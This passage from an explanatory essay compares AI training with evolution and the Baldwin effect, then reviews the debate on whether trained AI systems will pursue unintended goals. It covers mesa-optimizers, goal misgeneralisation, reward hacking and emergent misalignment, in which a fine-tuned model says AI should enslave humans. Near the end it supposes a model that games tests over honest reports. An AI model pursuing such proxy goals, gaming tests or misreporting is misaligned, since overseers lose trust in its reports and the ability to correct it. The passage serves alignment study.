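2. For each set, the researchers train a temporary version of the model on the notes.
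3. Each temporary version answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The researchers discard the temporary versions and train the original model to write notes like those that led to the best answers.

The temporary versions learn the passage, but the next round starts from the original weights. To that extent SEAL is Baldwinian, as MAML is. Its treatment of the notes is more Lamarckian. When a set of notes works, the researchers train the model directly on its text, which puts the successful act, and possibly some facts from the passage, into the weights.

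The table shows how well a seven-billion-parameter model answered questions about a passage it could no longer see.

| Extra training before the questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% |

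SEAL produced this improvement in only two rounds of 50 passages. The model had become better at learning, although nobody had deliberately trained it on the test passages beforehand.

In this experiment, backpropagation could not trace the score back through the temporary training, so Zweiger and colleagues sampled several sets of notes and kept what worked. The outer loop therefore depended on useful variants turning up by chance. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds, which is slow compared with checking the answer to a maths problem. Backpropagation's advantage over selection thus depends on whether it can trace the score through the inner process.

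Zweiger and colleagues also tried keeping the updates, so that the model learned one passage after another. It gradually got worse at answering questions about earlier passages, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Discarding the updates avoids this. The Lamarckian robots that inherited a controller for the wrong direction had a similar difficulty, because the same network had to hold both old and new learning.

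*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) builds on SEAL and describes a broader goal of letting a model write any program for changing itself, including its weights and the software around it. In practice, its models, like SEAL's, write only training data and settings for a fixed update procedure.

Test-time training temporarily changes a model's weights to suit the current input. These changes belong to the inner loop, even though weights usually correspond to the genotype. A change belongs to the outer loop if the next round starts from it, whether or not it is in the weights.

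Developers can copy learned behaviour directly, so a model that stops needing a prompt may not have undergone anything like genetic assimilation. Its developers may have trained it on its own answers. The comparison is safer in experiments such as those by Ku and colleagues, where nobody wrote the model's answers back into its weights.

### One model, and no hungry rivals

Evolution needs a population whose members differ, but developers usually train one set of weights. A model that performs badly does not die out, because the next training step can correct it. Ordinary training therefore has no close counterpart to the survival claim, that learning keeps a population alive until selection can adapt it. It also has no close counterpart to Papineau's "keeping up with the Joneses", in which a gene becomes more useful because rivals have learned a skill. A model's error in predicting a text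 does not depend on how well another model predicts it.

AI training still involves some competition, since developers compare versions of a model and keep the better ones, and some models train by playing against each other. *Selection As Noisy Channel* suggests looking for the population inside a single network, where circuits that generalise poorly might be displaced by ones that generalise better. This fits the evidence that in-context and in-weight strategies compete for space. But circuits do not have offspring, so results that depend on mating or mutation would need a separate argument.

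Having to learn is also less of a disadvantage for a model than for an animal, because a model doesn't risk starving or being eaten while it learns from a prompt. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One is born with 98% of its adult ability, and the other is born with only 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first will win, because more of its young survive and it can breed sooner. The second can win only if learning eventually makes it better than the first.

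However, the experiments by Ku and colleagues understated the disadvantage of learning in context, because they scored only the answer after the prompt, much as some simulations score animals only once they have finished learning. Training on ordinary text scores every token, including those at the start of a document, before the model has had much context to learn from. A model that already knows the subject makes fewer errors on those early tokens, so this training penalizes slow in-context learning.

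Long prompts also take computing time, but the training loss does not normally include that time. It affects the weights only if a developer acts to reduce it, for example by distilling the prompt. The prediction that a stable environment will eliminate plasticity because of the resources it uses is therefore weak for language models. The prediction that training will replace in-context learning where it makes mistakes is stronger.

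### Is training more like evolution or a lifetime?

The comparisons so far treat training as evolution and the use of a prompt as learning within a lifetime. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* instead treats the training of a network's weights as an animal's learning, and treats evolution as a slower loop that improves the small generating network. For ordinary AI systems, the slower loop would be researchers keeping the designs that train well.

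| | Training as evolution | Training as a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited part | Weights | Network design, learning method and starting weights |
| Learned part | What the model works out from its prompt | Changes to the weights during training |
| Building a new model from trained weights | Ordinary inheritance | Lamarckian inheritance |
| A possible Baldwin effect | Using prompts changes what training stores | What networks learn changes which designs researchers keep |

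Training can be compared to evolution because a released model can already do a great deal before anyone uses it, much as a foal can walk within hours of birth. Training also uses far more examples than any animal could encounter. Zador mentions an image system that learned from more than ten million questions with answers. A child would have to ask a question every second for several months to get as many. He says it might be just as accurate to call this kind of training "supervised evolution".

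Training changes the strength of each connection directly, as learning does in a brain, while evolution can affect connections only through the rules in the genome. Models also store names, dates and other details that no genome contains. Zador thinks training has to do the work of both evolution and individual learning.

If training is compared to a lifetime, the best examples of innate knowledge are in a network's design. Convolutional networks process images by applying the same small set of weights at every position, so they don't have to learn to recognize a cat separately on the left and right. Zador compares this to a constraint that evolution would supply in an animal. Researchers took the idea partly from studies of the visual system, so the design isn't evidence that something networks had learned became innate.

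Neither reading is right for every purpose. Experiments on prompts, such as those by Ku and colleagues, are relevant to the first reading. The experiments by Gupta and colleagues on evolved bodies are a better guide to the second, because evolution kept the designs that learned well and discarded everything the controllers had learned.

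## Does evolution show that trained AI systems will pursue unintended goals?

Some AI safety researchers treat human evolution as a warning about AI training. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet many of their descendants use contraception. In the same way, they argue, a trained AI system might pursue something other than what its developers trained it to do. The argument has five steps:

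1. Evolution selected organisms for reproductive success.
2. It produced humans, who can learn, plan and pursue goals.
3. Humans pursue many things other than reproductive success, as contraception shows.
4. AI training is also an outer loop that can produce an inner process with goals.
5. The goals of a trained AI system may therefore differ from the objective that its developers used to train it.

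The conclusion here is only that the goals may differ. Some people who use the argument believe the goals will almost certainly differ. To support that stronger claim, evolution and AI training would have to be alike in much more detail, and most of the objections are to this claim.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Much of the argument's vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

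A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may also be an optimizer, for example if it predicts the results of several plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimizer and such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". Programmers choose the base optimizer's objective, but the mesa-optimizer's objective is whichever one training happened to find that produced good scores.

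Suppose an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a point for reaching a door. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will score the same, so the scores can't be used to tell which goal an agent has learned. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent will navigate skilfully to the wrong thing. Making the agent's objective match the one used in training is called the inner alignment problem, and making the training objective match what the programmers want is called the outer alignment problem.

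In the comparison with biology, evolution is the base optimizer and the human brain is a mesa-optimizer. Plants are not mesa-optimizers, because they only carry out routines that selection has shaped. Humans can plan, which lets them do things that are new in evolutionary terms, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues do not rely much on this comparison. In a footnote, they call it an "evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, but say they do not expect it to withstand close scrutiny.

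Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the evolution analogy a much larger role in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in a chapter titled "You Don't Get What You Train For". Soares explained on the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sweet and fatty foods led them to eat healthily, until people invented Oreos and Doritos. New technology turned a small difference between what people pursued and what had been good for them into a large one. For similar reasons, he expects that the helpfulness of today's AI systems probably won't last as they become more capable.

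### Selection has no goal to miss

Natural selection does not want anything, so it seems odd to say that humans have failed to do what it wanted. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, an online essay, makes this objection but also shows how to avoid it by comparing selection to a loss function, the measure of error that training reduces, rather than to a goal. The claim is then that humans do not try to minimise the loss that shaped them, and AI systems may not either.

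The essay also argues that people who use the analogy often describe this loss wrongly. Selection favours the spread of heritable traits, not the number of copies of a DNA molecule. If the number of molecules counted, animals could easily improve their fitness by storing extra copies of the genome in every cell. A parent who hopes to pass on some of their traits therefore wants something quite close to what selection favours.

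Kaj Sotala objects that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not a target that selection aims at. Selection gave our ancestors a set of drives, such as hunger and sexual desire, and we still have them.

Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, answers with a story that doesn't involve evolution. An imaginary demigod named Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to reproduce as successfully as possible. She gives them a powerful ability to learn and innate drives to avoid pain and eat sugar. She tests her design in Africa, finds that it works, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people still have all those drives, but they are taking contraceptive pills, suppressing their appetites with Ozempic and exploring video games instead of the countryside.

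Unlike selection, Ev has a goal that her design can fail to achieve. Her position also resembles that of an AI developer who chooses a learning algorithm and a reward, tests the result and releases it. The story answers the objection, but Ev is fictional, so her surprise illustrates a risk but gives no evidence of how likely it is. Real humans at least show that a process can produce minds with goals other than reproductive success.

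### Have humans really abandoned reproduction?

Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace dispute the claim about contraception. As Byrnes summarises their view, humans have not gone extinct, most people still want children, and our descendants may settle other planets. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* adds that our supposedly misaligned drives led to industrial civilisation and a population explosion. People with a stronger urge to reproduce might have done less of the work that made this possible.

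Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, replies that two goals can lead to similar behaviour in ordinary conditions and very different behaviour in extreme ones. Parents would probably not stop loving their children if the children replaced their own genomes with something else. Love for children and genetic fitness have usually led to the same behaviour, but technology could make them diverge further. Byrnes points out that if people explicitly wanted to maximise their genetic fitness, men would offer their life savings for the chance to donate sperm.

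Cannell and Grace make a good case about results so far, and Soares makes a good one about motives. An AI developer would need to worry about both, because a system with the wrong motive can behave well while its options resemble those it had in training. But the human example does not show how bad the results will be when the options change. People have far fewer children than they could, but still far more than they would if selection had left them indifferent to sex and babies.

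### Human learning as the better comparison

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope (2023) accepts that people do not maximise their fitness, but denies that this is evidence about AI. He argues that evolution shaped the genes that build a brain and its reward system, but that each person's values form through learning, which continues throughout life. People come to love ice cream, for example, by tasting it. In Pope's view, the usual account misidentifies the training when it claims that evolution trained humans in the ancestral environment and then released them into the modern one, where they began to behave differently.

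On this view, ancient and modern people are two separate training runs. The same kind of learner grew up with different data and, unsurprisingly, came to want different things. The warning about AI depends on a different case, in which one trained system changes its behaviour when its surroundings change.

Evolution also had no way to correct a person's values as they formed. Pope estimates that if a brain updates twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while selection acts once. To repeat evolution's failure, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose reward made no reference to human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process that shapes it, and let it run unsupervised, which Pope considers extremely foolish.

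Pope argues convincingly against the claim that human evolution gives us reason to expect misaligned AI. But learning within a lifetime does not reliably make people want whatever their reward system rewards. Byrnes, for example, does not want to take cocaine, although it would strongly stimulate his reward system. Most people would welcome this gap between reward and desire, but a developer would be less likely to welcome a gap that led a model away from the behaviour its training rewarded.

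Byrnes agrees with Pope that supervision makes a great difference, since Ev left humans alone for 100,000 years, which no sensible developer would do with an AI system. But he doubts that supervision can keep up with a system that makes discoveries by itself and builds on them. Each discovery gives the system options that nobody considered when choosing its reward, just as ice cream was not among the foods in Ev's tests. Whether Pope's reassurance holds therefore depends on how independently developers let such systems work, which cannot be determined from evolution or human learning.

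#### What dogs suggest

Another online essay, *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, offers a third comparison, to selective breeding. A person's reward system is largely fixed and sometimes rewards cruelty or cheating, but dog breeders, like AI developers, can choose what to reward. Over about ten thousand years beside humans, dogs have evolved lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and a strong release of the bonding hormone oxytocin in response to human faces. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

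Training should have an advantage over breeding because it adjusts each weight directly instead of depending on useful mutations to arise. Language models can also represent complicated ideas such as human welfare, which no dog's genome encodes. The essay acknowledges that a model may understand an idea without being motivated by it.

Even the example of dogs is only partly reassuring. In the essay's thought experiment, superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who love them more and play with them better. A dog that is safe as a pet might not be safe with that much power. Soares makes a similar point about sweet food.

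### Who designs the learner?

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes (2021) separately objects to the idea that developers will create artificial general intelligence (AGI) the way evolution created brains. AGI is AI that can learn and reason across all kinds of subjects. Byrnes says the analogy requires an automatic outer search that finds an inner algorithm, does most of the design work itself, and is no longer needed once the inner algorithm is running. He expected the development of AGI to have at most two of these features.

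His main reason is that automatic search is good at designing programs that recognise images but bad at designing learning algorithms. An image-recognition program is extremely complicated but takes little computation to run, so a computer can test it millions of times. Learning algorithms follow fairly simple principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. People had invented every learning algorithm in common use, much as engineers designed aeroplanes without using an evolutionary search.

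Byrnes therefore compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and a lifetime of learning to the training of a model. This is the second reading in the previous section, with engineers in place of evolution. The comparison would change little if AI systems wrote the code, as long as they worked by understanding the problem rather than by blind search.

The best counterexample is in-context learning, which GPT-3 acquired without anyone designing it. Byrnes acknowledged that GPT-3 was in some sense a learning algorithm found by automatic search, but he did not think this kind of learning would be enough for AGI. He seems less likely to be right now that language models can work through long and difficult problems without changing their weights.

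Despite his objection, Byrnes expects serious inner alignment problems, including unintended goals, whether people or an automatic search designs the learner. He accepts evolution as an example of what can happen, but not as a forecast of how developers will build AI.

### Models that learned something else

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that direct evidence should now replace the analogy with evolution. Most wars kill fewer than a million people, but nobody should use that to estimate the deaths in a particular war when battlefield reports are available. Researchers can likewise train AI systems and see what they pursue.

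The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The report calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the training rewarded the right thing but the agent learned the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the reward itself is a poor substitute for what the developers want. For example, feedback from human evaluators made some AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often.

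An agent that misses the coin might just be confused by an unfamiliar scene. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested this explanation using simulated levels. The intended goal and a substitute, or proxy, called for the same behaviour in ordinary levels but different behaviour in "distinguishing" levels. The researchers varied the mixture of levels and the training method, then scored the agents on both goals.

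The agents remained capable in ordinary levels. When they did badly at the intended goal in levels that distinguished it from the proxy, they did well at the proxy, even though the researchers had never used the proxy in training. The agents had kept their skills but were using them to pursue the proxy.

A proxy goal can survive a great deal of training. Suppose, for illustration, that the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior in one level in 10,000, and that an agent pursuing the proxy scores zero there and full marks everywhere else. Its average score is only 0.01% below perfect, so a method that rewards average performance puts almost no pressure on the agent to change. The last few question marks in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation persisted partly for the same reason.

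Regret is the gap between an agent's score on a level and the best possible score. The proxy-seeking agent has no regret on ordinary levels but maximum regret on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal. In the experiments, finding high-regret levels and training the agent on them reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not always prevent it. This result favours Pope's view that developers can correct what evolution could not, but only if training includes some levels that distinguish the two goals.

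Language models can also learn more than their training examples require. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and did not mention the flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave almost none. The effect disappeared when the training requests explained that the insecure code was for a computer security class.

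Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists later cases where the narrow training consisted of harmful advice, unpopular tastes in art, or reward hacking (earning a reward by a trick instead of doing the task). According to the essay on selective breeding, people's values do not usually swing so far after a few recent rewards. Comparing AI training with human learning would therefore have been a poor way to predict this result.

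These experiments are evidence that training can produce behaviour directed at something its designers did not intend. They do not show that the systems are mesa-optimizers. An agent can head for the coin's old position by following a learned routine, without representing a goal or searching for ways to achieve it. Hubinger and colleagues likewise distinguish the objective a system's behaviour seems to serve from the one it actually uses. GPT-4o's hostile answers are even harder to interpret, because a model that gives them 20% of the time on selected questions may have an unstable persona rather than a settled aim.

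### Could training make an inferred goal innate?

The Baldwin effect is largely absent from this debate, but the hiding effect suggests a reason why humans have no inborn desire to maximise their fitness. If ancestral people who followed their drives and learned from experience raised an average of 3.9 children out of a possible 4, a desire for fitness itself would have improved their success by less than 3%. It would also have been difficult to inherit. Hubinger and colleagues point out that early humans could not have inferred the existence of DNA from anything they saw or felt, so their genes would have had to supply the concept, which a taste for sugar does not require.

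Something similar to the Baldwin effect might occur in AI training. Suppose a model trains on millions of programming tasks and infers from each prompt that the aim is to make the code pass its tests. At first, it pursues this aim only when the prompt suggests it. If the aim never changes, long training might store it in the weights, and the model might then try to pass tests even when a user wants something else, such as an honest report that the code does not work.

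This hypothesis is untested, and nobody in the debate over evolution and AI goals seems to have proposed it. The nearest evidence is from Ku and colleagues, who found that some small transformers shifted from using their prompts to using their weights, but these models were learning labels and curves, not goals. If goals follow the same pattern, a shift is most likely when the aim stays the same throughout training and the model sometimes fails to infer it. When every prompt states the aim clearly, there is little pressure to store it in the weights. Wen and colleagues found sudden reversals in large models, which suggests that such a shift might not be permanent.

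Inoculation prompting, which the essay on selective breeding mentions as a defence against emergent misalignment, may depend on this lack of pressure. Developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, and the model then tends to show less of that behaviour when the instruction is absent. One plausible explanation is that the instruction already produces the behaviour, so training puts less pressure on the weights to change, as in the hiding effect. In the experiment by Betley and colleagues, asking for insecure code for a computer-security class may have worked in a similar way, by giving the model a harmless reason to write it.

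An experiment could test whether in-context learning helps train a goal into a model's weights. Researchers would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same rewards, but include clues to the goal in only one copy's prompts. They would then give both copies prompts that pointed to a different goal. If the copy trained with clues pursued the old goal more persistently, or had acquired it sooner, in-context learning would have helped. If the two copies behaved alike, the reward would have been enough by itself, just as selection alone was enough to produce extra wing veins in D907, the inbred line of flies that evolved them with or without heat.
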